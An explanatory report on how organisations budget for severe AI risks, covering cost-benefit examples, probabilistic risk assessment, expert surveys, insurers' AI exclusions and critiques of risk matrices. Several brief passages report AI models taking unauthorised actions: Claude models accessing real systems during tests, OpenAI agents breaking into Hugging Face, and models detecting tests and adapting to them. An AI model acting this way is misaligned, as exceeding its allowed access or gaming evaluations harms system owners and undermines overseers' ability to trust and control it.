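# Setting safety budgets for severe AI risks that are hard to measure or unprofitable to reduce

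## What a safety budget is and why it can miss the worst risks

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) run risks of very different sizes, from a chatbot that misquotes a price to a model that helps an attacker make a biological weapon. A safety budget is the money, staff, computing power, time and potential revenue that an organisation gives up to reduce these risks.

Managers tend to set a safety budget like any other, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the losses it should prevent. This works when losses are frequent and moderate and fall on the organisation itself. It works much less well for rare and very severe harms, because nobody can state their probability with confidence and most of the damage would fall on outsiders. The difficulty is greatest for frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose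 AI models.

### What goes into the budget

Money is the most obvious part of a safety budget, and it pays for security equipment, outside testers and the safety team's salaries. The other four parts are easier to overlook because accounts may not list them under safety.

Engineers who are strengthening a company's defences can't build products at the same time. From early April 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* quotes the company as saying that the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic would have paid the engineers anyway, so what it gave up was new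 features and research.

Computing power works the same way, because a chip that is checking a model's answers for danger cannot also serve a customer or train the next model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that such checks used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. By August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Such figures mean little unless readers know what they are percentages of. For example, Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for safety work, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), covers only one week of research and development computing.

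Delays are part of what a company gives up for safety, even when they involve no direct spending. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Axios reported that Anthropic then paused some training environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which models run). In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard, because its Astra models might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

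Forgone revenue is the money a company gives up by declining to make a sale. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own and comes without a breakdown, and he said the aim was to defend America's lead in AI. A developer that withholds a product for fear of accidents also forgoes revenue.

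An organisation can often substitute one of these sacrifices for another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing power for safety must come from one of the other two. If it comes from customers, they lose service now, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. The developer's choice therefore affects who loses out.

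### The basic terms

Deciding how large the budget should be requires a few terms from risk management, which the example of a bank that puts a chatbot on its website can illustrate. *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

Likelihood is the probability or frequency of an event over a stated period. For example, the bank's engineers might estimate a 1 in 20 chance each year that the chatbot leaks a batch of account details. Severity is how much harm the event does if it happens, here $10 million in compensation and repairs. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is $500,000 a year. Expected losses from different events add up, so if the chatbot also misquotes loan terms 100 times a year, at $2,000 each time, the bank's total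 expected loss is $700,000 a year.

A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. A filter that catches account numbers before the chatbot sends them might cut the chance of a leak to 1 in 100 a year. The risk that remains, here an expected loss of $100,000 a year, is called the residual risk.

The bank has other choices besides the filter. Standards use a wider term, risk treatment, for deciding what to do about a risk, and the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for public bodies, sorts the options into four categories. Applied to the chatbot, they are:

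- avoid the risk (the bank does not launch the chatbot);
- reduce it (the bank installs the filter);
- share it (the bank buys insurance, or its contract makes the chatbot's supplier pay for leaks);
- accept it (the bank launches the chatbot as it is and bears any loss).

Neither insuring against a leak nor accepting the risk of one helps prevent it. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "mitigation" only for measures that reduce harm, which excludes acceptance and risk transfer, such as insurance. The distinction makes only a modest difference for a leaked account number, since money can largely compensate the customer. It matters more for a severe risk, because a developer can insure itself fully without reducing the danger to everyone else.

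### Hard to measure and unprofitable to reduce

The bank's calculation worked because the bank had the numbers it needed and would itself pay for the losses. Either condition can fail without the other. A company may still have a reason to reduce a risk that nobody can quantify, though people often assume it doesn't. The table gives one AI case for each combination of the two conditions.

| | Reducing the risk pays the company | Reducing the risk costs the company more than it returns |
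|---|---|---|
| **Good data on likelihood** | Payment fraud on the company's own service | Scams that use cloned voices against people who are not customers |
| **Little or no data on likelihood** | Harm to users that drives customers away | Help with making biological weapons |

Payment fraud is the easy case. It happens every day, the company logs each instance, and each one it prevents is money kept.

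Cloned-voice scams can be nearly as easy to count, since victims report them to banks and the police. But if the victims aren't customers of the company whose speech software the criminals used, stricter identity checks would cost the company sales while the savings went to other people. Even with more data, the company would have little financial reason to tighten its checks unless a law made it compensate the victims.

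Harm to users is the reverse case, because reducing it can be profitable even when it is hard to measure. A chatbot that people use for companionship may deepen some users' distress, and the company may have no idea how many, because customers who leave seldom explain why. But customers who stay keep paying, so the company has a reason to look for better evidence that a precaution is profitable, even though it may never be able to prove it.

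AI help with biological weapons is a risk that is both hard to measure and unprofitable for a developer to reduce. Ziosi and colleagues point out that historical data are sparse or absent for many low-probability, high-severity risks, and the victims would be the public at large. Theft of an AI model by a foreign state belongs in the same cell of the table if the thief intends to use the model against other people.

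When a risk has no estimate, people setting a budget can easily treat it as zero. NIST warns that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Yet the same guidance advises organisations to prioritise resources by the assessed level of risk and the potential impact, which leaves them without direction when they cannot assess the level. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution. It aims to let organisations identify and mitigate a risk, and let outsiders verify that they have done so, even when the risk's probability and consequences cannot be measured. This allows work to start, but a finance director still cannot use it to decide whether the work deserves $4 million or $400 million.

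### Two measures in one budget round

The following example is fictional, and its figures are round numbers. A frontier developer worth $100 billion is considering two measures.

Measure A is a fraud filter. It costs $20 million a year and saves the developer $50 million a year.

Measure B protects the developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Measure B costs $400 million a year and halves the chance of a theft that would do $1 trillion of harm to others. Experts' estimates of that chance range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year.

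Real developers face something like measure B. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft of its models among the areas where the company must improve quickly, and the company expects many of the roadmap's goals to need large company-wide efforts. Such an effort would take staff time and money and slow down research. The example converts all of this into dollars.

Measure B's yearly benefit to the outside world is half the yearly likelihood of theft multiplied by $1 trillion. Experts defend estimates of that likelihood as low as 1 in 100,000 and as high as 1 in 100. At the low estimate, the benefit is $5 million a year, a small fraction of the cost. At the high estimate, it is $5 billion a year, more than twelve times the cost.

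Suppose each team in the company submits its requests with a cost and an expected saving, and the finance department ranks them by return and approves them from the top until the money runs out. Measure A returns $2.50 for every dollar, an estimate supported by last year's fraud losses, and the department approves it without much discussion. Measure B costs twenty times as much. Its benefit is between $5 million and $5 billion, but none of that is income or savings for the developer, so the team leaves the line for expected savings empty. Managers who are neither careless nor callous could still ask for better evidence and put measure B off until next year.

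The developer would also lose from a theft: trade secrets, customers and perhaps its licence to operate. But its owners cannot lose more than the company's worth of $100 billion, which is a tenth of the harm to others. Even if a theft wiped out all of that, halving its likelihood would save the owners between $500,000 and $500 million a year. Measure B would save them more than it costs only if the chance of theft were above 1 in 125 a year, close to the top of the experts' range.

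Solving only one of the two problems would not be enough to get measure B funded either. If the experts agreed on a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm to others for $400 million. That would be worthwhile for society, but the owners would get back at most $50 million. If instead the law made the developer liable for the full $1 trillion, and the developer could (unrealistically) pay it, the managers would still have to choose between benefit estimates of $5 million and $5 billion, with no agreed way to do so.

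Waiting does not help much. If the true chance of theft is 1 in 100 a year, the developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a theft without measure B, and about a 95% chance with it. A decade without a theft would therefore be weak evidence of whether the measure works. Each autumn, after another year without a theft, the managers would have the same disputed estimates and the same grounds for putting the measure off again. With fraud, by contrast, the developer can compare its losses before and after the filter within months.

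Postponing a measure is also a way of treating the risk, though nobody may describe it as one. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, a collection of definitions from different countries, includes one that lists "retaining the risk by informed decision" as an option. A developer that puts off measure B every year retains the risk, but through scheduling decisions in which nobody has to say that a chance of $1 trillion in harm to others is acceptable.

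Anyone deciding on a measure like B faces three questions. The most immediate is how to rank the risk it addresses against others when its likelihood is in dispute. Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by a band of likelihood and a band of severity. The second question is whether $400 million a year is too much, too little or about right when the benefit could differ by a factor of a thousand. The third, which standards bodies and lawmakers have to settle, is whether a developer may cite the measure's cost as a reason for refusing it if it would never pay for itself.

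## How AI harms differ from damage to physical assets in what can be measured

The experts in the example disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance that someone steals the developer's model weights. Engineers who estimate losses on physical equipment rarely face such a wide range because they can count past failures of similar equipment. Some AI losses can be counted in the same way, but for others almost none of the necessary information exists.

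### The expected loss on a pump

Suppose a water company owns 400 pumps of the same model. Its asset register lists each pump's age, location and replacement value, which is $40,000. Installing a new pump and supplying customers in the meantime costs another $10,000, so each failure costs $50,000.

According to the maintenance log, the 400 pumps failed 60 times over five years. That is 60 failures in 2,000 pump-years, or a rate of 3% a year. The expected loss is therefore 400 × 3% × $50,000, or $600,000 a year.

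Those five years may have been lucky or unlucky, but if the pumps fail independently, 60 failures are enough to put the true rate between about 2.3% and 3.9%, and the expected loss between about $460,000 and $770,000. That is precise enough for most decisions. For example, a better seal that costs $200 a year per pump and halves the failures would save at least $570 a year per pump, so the manager can buy it without waiting for better data.

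The company's loss also can't exceed $20 million, which is what it would pay if every pump failed at once. The same reasoning works for a warehouse that has never caught fire. The owner's insurer has records of fires in many similar buildings, and property damage can't exceed the value of the building and its stock.

### Which conditions fail for AI

The pump calculation relies first on a long record of failures. Nobody has such a record for thefts of model weights that led to mass harm. Records of smaller AI failures exist but are patchy. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, depend on voluntary reports, and that developers disclose little about how people use their models. A count of incidents does not give a failure rate without a count of uses, because a hundred incidents could come from a million uses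 or a billion.

The record must also describe the equipment in use now. A pump installed this year is much like the pumps in the log, but developers release new AI models every few months and also change existing ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

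Unlike wear on a pump, a theft is planned by someone who looks for the weakest point in a company's defences. If measure B blocks remote access to the weights, the thief may bribe an employee instead, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Shops and banks have the same problem, but they suffer thefts often enough to keep their figures up to date. An AI model may also get round a safeguard in a way that its designers never considered.

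Another condition is that failures happen separately. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a prompt that defeats one copy is likely to defeat them all. Suppose the water company's 400 pumps all ran the same faulty software, and the fault had a 3% chance each year of stopping every pump at once. The expected loss would still be $600,000 a year, but the company would lose nothing in most years and $20 million about once every 33 years. Its log would also be far less useful, because five years would provide only five observations. The company would have an 86% chance of seeing no failure in that time and might conclude that the pumps were safe.

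Harm to other people is harder to value than damage to the company's own property, but some of it can be valued. If a pump bursts and floods a neighbour's house, a builder can price the repairs. Courts also know how to value some harms done by AI, though the amounts are open to dispute. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google after an AI-written search summary falsely stated that Wolf River faced a lawsuit from a state attorney general. Wolf River put its lost sales in 2024 at $25 million and is seeking more than $110 million. With stolen model weights, nobody knows in advance who the victims would be or how many.

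Some harms have no market price. An accountant can work out what a bank lost because a biased model refused good borrowers, but cannot put a price on the borrowers' right to fair treatment, the public's trust in what it reads, or the power a small group might gain over a government. Ziosi and colleagues consider discrimination and human-rights harms hard to measure even with rough scores.

Finally, engineers can expect a pump to behave in the field as it did on a test bench. AI testers have less assurance of this because, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn, capable models can detect a test and adapt to it. Tests also set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a more skilled user may get dangerous help from it where testers failed.

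Some AI losses do meet these conditions. The developer's figures on payment fraud stay current even though fraudsters change their methods. Any company can estimate the loss from an outage by multiplying the hours lost by its hourly revenue. Individual incidents can also have a clear cost. AI Central reports that the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. Conversely, some physical risks, such as severe nuclear accidents, have very little failure history.

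### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have a way to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into smaller events and combines their probabilities. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries now use it. A simplified assessment of a reactor, with invented figures, would go as follows:

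1. The engineers choose the accident they want to prevent, here damage to the reactor core, and list the events that could start it. One is a loss of grid power, which happens once in 20 years.
2. They draw an event tree, which follows each starting event forward through the plant's safeguards. When grid power fails, two diesel generators should start. If neither does, the cooling stops and the core overheats.
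3. They draw a fault tree for each safeguard, which works backwards from its failure to possible causes, such as a flat battery. Test records show that each generator fails to start once in 50 attempts.
4. They multiply the probabilities along the branch. If the generators fail independently, the result is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000 a year.
5. They look for causes that would disable several safeguards together. If contaminated fuel stops both generators once in 500 attempts, this adds 1/20 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000 a year.
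6. They add up the branches, which gives about 1 in 8,300 a year, and state how uncertain the result is.

The shared fuel supply matters five times as much as separate faults in the two generators. The engineers could work this out from data on generators, without any core accidents to study. Aviation works on the same principle. Wisakanto and colleagues cite requirements that the probability of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

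Data on the parts of an AI system are also missing. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore divide the path from the model to the harm into steps and ask assessors to estimate the probability of each.

Their assessors examine the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They then write a scenario as a chain of events. To estimate its likelihood, they might multiply the chance that the model has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone would then misuse it, and the chance that the misuse would cause harm. They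 place the result in one of nine broad bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and the harm in one of six severity levels.

The assessors record their evidence and assumptions at each step. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that still seems justified. A spreadsheet then converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9 and shows the highest level for each group of features.

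Tests can supply some of the inputs. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, for example, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence for one step. For many other steps they have only expert judgment, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different teams may not reproduce each other's results. They argue that a rough estimate with written reasons is still better than calling a risk "plausible", since other people can examine and challenge the reasons. That argument seems right for finding dangers, but the rule of keeping the highest estimate makes the results less suitable for a budget. A finance director who used them to calculate expected losses would tend to get figures that are too high.

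The method might produce the estimates below for the developer's model weights. The ranges are invented, like the rest of the example, and each step assumes that the step above it has happened.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group makes a serious attempt this year | 1 in 10 | Almost certain |
| The group copies the weights | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| It uses them to do $1 trillion of harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
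| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The experts differ by only a factor of ten on each of the three steps, but those differences multiply to the overall factor of a thousand. Breaking the likelihood into steps also lets the developer study one step at a time, for example by hiring people to try to steal the weights. If this testing put the chance of a successful theft at 1 in 30, the overall likelihood would lie between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 300 a year, and halving it would be worth between about $17 million and $1.7 billion. Measure B's cost of $400 million would still fall inside that range, so better data on one step would help but would not settle whether to pay for the measure.

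### A laboratory trial of one step

Real experiments on a single step can also leave a wide range of estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to make a virus, which is one step on the path from an AI model to a biological attack.

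They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The main test was whether they could complete three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

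Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

AI may still help novices despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

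The pooled result helps in estimating the risk of an attack because it makes a very large effect on this step unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. But two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out before the eight weeks were over. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it wasn't designed to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The upper end of the interval for the main test is eleven times the lower end, so even a costly and careful trial left about as much uncertainty as each of the invented ranges in the table.

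### Asking experts for the whole probability

Researchers can also skip the separate steps and ask experts how likely the final harm is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks in a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

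For each risk, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, lists ten areas of harm that the experts considered, including privacy and democratic norms. The experts answered once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they add pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

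The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are added. Among the five most severe risks, the highest figure Saeri and colleagues report is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These percentages are much less reliable than the pump's 3%. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe rather than as real-world frequencies. The 21.5% has a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval is for the panel's average opinion. A larger panel would narrow it even if no one had learned more about AI.

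Another problem is that the scale puts very different harms at the same level. If 1 million deaths and $100 billion in damage were equally bad, a life would be worth $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

A company also cannot add the risks together, because they overlap. An AI model that helps to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the 18 risks as separate and independent would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years, but the overlap makes that figure meaningless. The survey is better suited to its stated purpose of setting priorities. A developer can use it to decide which dangers to examine first, but not to estimate how much harm its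 own safeguards would prevent, because the survey covers AI as a whole.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a stronger incentive than survey panels to estimate risks accurately, because they lose money if they charge too little. Their willingness to cover an AI harm is therefore a rough test of whether anyone can estimate it.

AI Central reports that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

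Other insurers can now do the same with ready-made wording. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard terms that most US commercial insurers use, produced three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes the exclusions as part of a move away from "silent AI" cover, in which a policy pays for an AI loss because its wording doesn't mention AI.

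Much of that older cover still exists. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that the ISO exclusion is optional and that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. Employment practices insurance, for instance, may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. AI exclusions are also not yet common in cyber policies, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A company in Hugging Face's position may therefore be able to claim on its cyber insurance. The operator of the agents would find it harder to claim, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on others.

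A few insurers do price AI errors. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million, and specialist firms such as Testudo have entered the market. Insurers often set the terms of these policies by running simulations to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. As with the pump log, this works because the insurer can count failures, in this case a chatbot's wrong answers to thousands of test questions.

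The risk of many simultaneous claims puts insurers off, as does the size of a loss. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But they cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. This is the problem of the 400 pumps with the same faulty software, spread across an insurer's customers.

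The largest developers need cover for this kind of event. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it may be unable to insure itself adequately. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company as saying that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies commonly list many risks in such filings, but at least one insurer also reports a shortage. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover and that nobody sells it.

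Insurers may lack the expertise to measure a risk or the capacity to pay claims on it, and these are separate obstacles. Better data could improve their expertise, but a $1 trillion claim could be too large for them to pay even if everyone agreed on its probability. Some exclusions may also have a commercial motive, since Jones Day notes that insurers are trying to sell AI cover as a separate product. A refusal to insure is therefore weaker evidence that a risk can't be measured than it first appears.

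The water company could check its estimate of $600,000 a year by asking several insurers for quotes on its pumps. The developer in the example has no such check on its estimates for the theft of its weights. Even if a policy like Munich Re's covered theft, its $50 million limit would be one twenty-thousandth of the harm to others.

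## How risk matrices rank severe risks of unknown likelihood

An organisation that can't calculate an expected loss can still sort its risks into rough groups with a risk matrix. The method is attractive for AI because it needs only a broad band for each risk's likelihood and severity. But when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, as they do for the theft of the developer's model weights, experts disagree even about which band is right.

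### How a five-by-five matrix works

The UK Government published its AI Risk Management Toolkit for public-sector AI projects on 8 September 2026. A project team scores each risk from 1 to 5, separately for likelihood and for impact, the toolkit's word for severity. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
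| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

Other measures cover staff, users and reputation. For example, a rise of more than 8% in complaints also counts as level 5, or "catastrophic". For harms that nobody can count, such as a loss of public trust, the team asks experts and the people affected to help choose a score.

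The team then multiplies the two scores to get a result between 1 and 25. The 25 combinations can be drawn as a grid called a risk matrix, the name used in CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, a government web page that summarises the toolkit. Many organisations colour the cells. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green usually means a risk is acceptable, yellow that users should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that they must mitigate it.

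The UK guidance attaches no such instruction to any score, even 25. Teams instead compare each risk with their organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take, to choose how to treat it. Appetite has five levels, from "averse" to "eager". A department averse to security risks would tolerate no data leaks, while an eager one could accept a risk of leaks with the same score. The guidance describes avoidance as usually suitable when both the potential impact and the cost of mitigation are too high, so an expensive precaution can be a reason to drop a project.

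Theft of the developer's weights would score only 5 out of 25 on these scales. Its impact is catastrophic, but every expert puts its likelihood far below 5%, so it gets the lowest likelihood score. A five-hour outage with a 30% chance would score 9 and rank above the theft.

The toolkit's scales suit a government department, for which £1 million is a serious loss. A frontier developer that copied them could not distinguish a $2 million loss from a $1 trillion one, or a 4% chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Multiplying the scores makes this worse. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that ranks show only an order, so arithmetic on them has no clear meaning. On the UK scale, a catastrophic loss is at least 100 times as large as a negligible one, but its score is only five times as high.

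### One theft, three ratings

A developer could use narrower bands for rare events. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) did this in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* for infections spread by blood transfusions, whose frequencies differed by a factor of about a million. The upper limit of each of their main frequency bands was ten times the lower limit.

The invented matrix below uses categories of the same width for likelihood, measured as a chance per year. Scores up to 5 are green, scores from 6 to 14 are yellow, and scores of 15 or more are red.

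| Severity | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 to certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | 5 green | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
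| $10 million to $100 million | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| Under $10 million | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green |

The experts' estimates for the theft range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which covers the three lowest likelihood bands. A manager who trusts the most optimistic expert rates the theft green, one who trusts the most pessimistic rates it red, and one who picks a figure in the middle rates it yellow. Suppose the developer also loses $80 million to payment fraud every year, and the fraud scores 10. The theft could rank below the fraud, level with it or above it, depending on which estimate the manager uses.

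Verbal labels such as "unlikely" would add to the disagreement. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood such labels very differently even when given guidelines on what the labels meant.

The managers might compromise on yellow. Later readers of the risk list would then see a 10 for both the theft and fraud, with no sign that the fraud score comes from the accounts and the theft score from a midpoint between experts' estimates.

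### Cox's analysis

The best-known critique of risk matrices is by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined whether their ratings agree with the underlying quantities, which here means expected losses. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions that he thought a sensible matrix should meet:

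- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks with the same expected loss have the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it only for red and green cells.

These conditions leave little choice in how to colour the grid. In particular, a green cell cannot share an edge with a red one. A line joining risks with the same expected loss slopes downwards across the grid, because severity must fall as likelihood rises. If a green cell and a red cell shared an edge, such a line would cross it. Some risks in the green cell would then lie above the line and have a higher expected loss than some risks in the red cell below it, which breaks weak consistency.

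Cox's scales start at zero, so a line of constant, very small expected loss passes through every cell in the lowest likelihood band, including the one for the most severe harms. This means none of those cells can be red, and the three conditions require them all to be green. A three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours has only one valid colouring. The lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band are green, the corner with the highest likelihood and severity is red (one cell in the smaller matrix, four in the larger), and everything else is yellow.

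This result is awkward for severe, unlikely harms because a matrix that follows Cox's rules, with a lowest likelihood band from zero to 5%, must rate the theft green. The rating is logical, since that band also includes almost impossible catastrophes, but it gives no warning about catastrophes that are merely rare.

The developer's matrix uses different scales, but its colours still violate weak consistency. If the chance of theft is 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $50 million a year, yet the matrix rates it green. A lawsuit with a 1 in 8 chance of costing $120 million is rated red, although its expected loss is only $15 million. JPT reports that most of the papers it examined had similar mistakes, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

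Risks in the same cell can also have very different expected losses, which Cox calls range compression. A 1 in 800 annual chance of $12 billion in harm and a 1 in 125 annual chance of $1 trillion in harm both score 15, but the first has an expected loss of $15 million a year and the second $8 billion, more than 500 times as much. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

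Risk matrices rank some pairs of risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but each one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

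A matrix can even rank risks worse than chance when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. Cox showed this with a two-by-two grid that scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. In the example, the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 rates medium because its likelihood is high, but its expected loss is only 0.035. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates low because both scores are low, yet its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has an expected loss below 0.125, and every low risk has one above it. The matrix therefore misranks every pair of one medium and one low risk, while a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly.

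A frontier developer may well have this mix of frequent, moderate losses and rare catastrophes. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same mix in many fields, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious harms rarer. They tested Cox's warning on 12 blood infections in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. In these data, frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81).

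The matrix showed range compression, since the risks it rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. But every infection it rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues found ranking errors only after they added four artificial data points. They concluded that Cox's problem is real but had limited practical scope in their data, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

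### The case for using a matrix anyway

Many practitioners value discussing the risks while filling in a matrix as much as the ratings themselves. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that matrices promote discussion, keep workshops on track and present complicated information concisely. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

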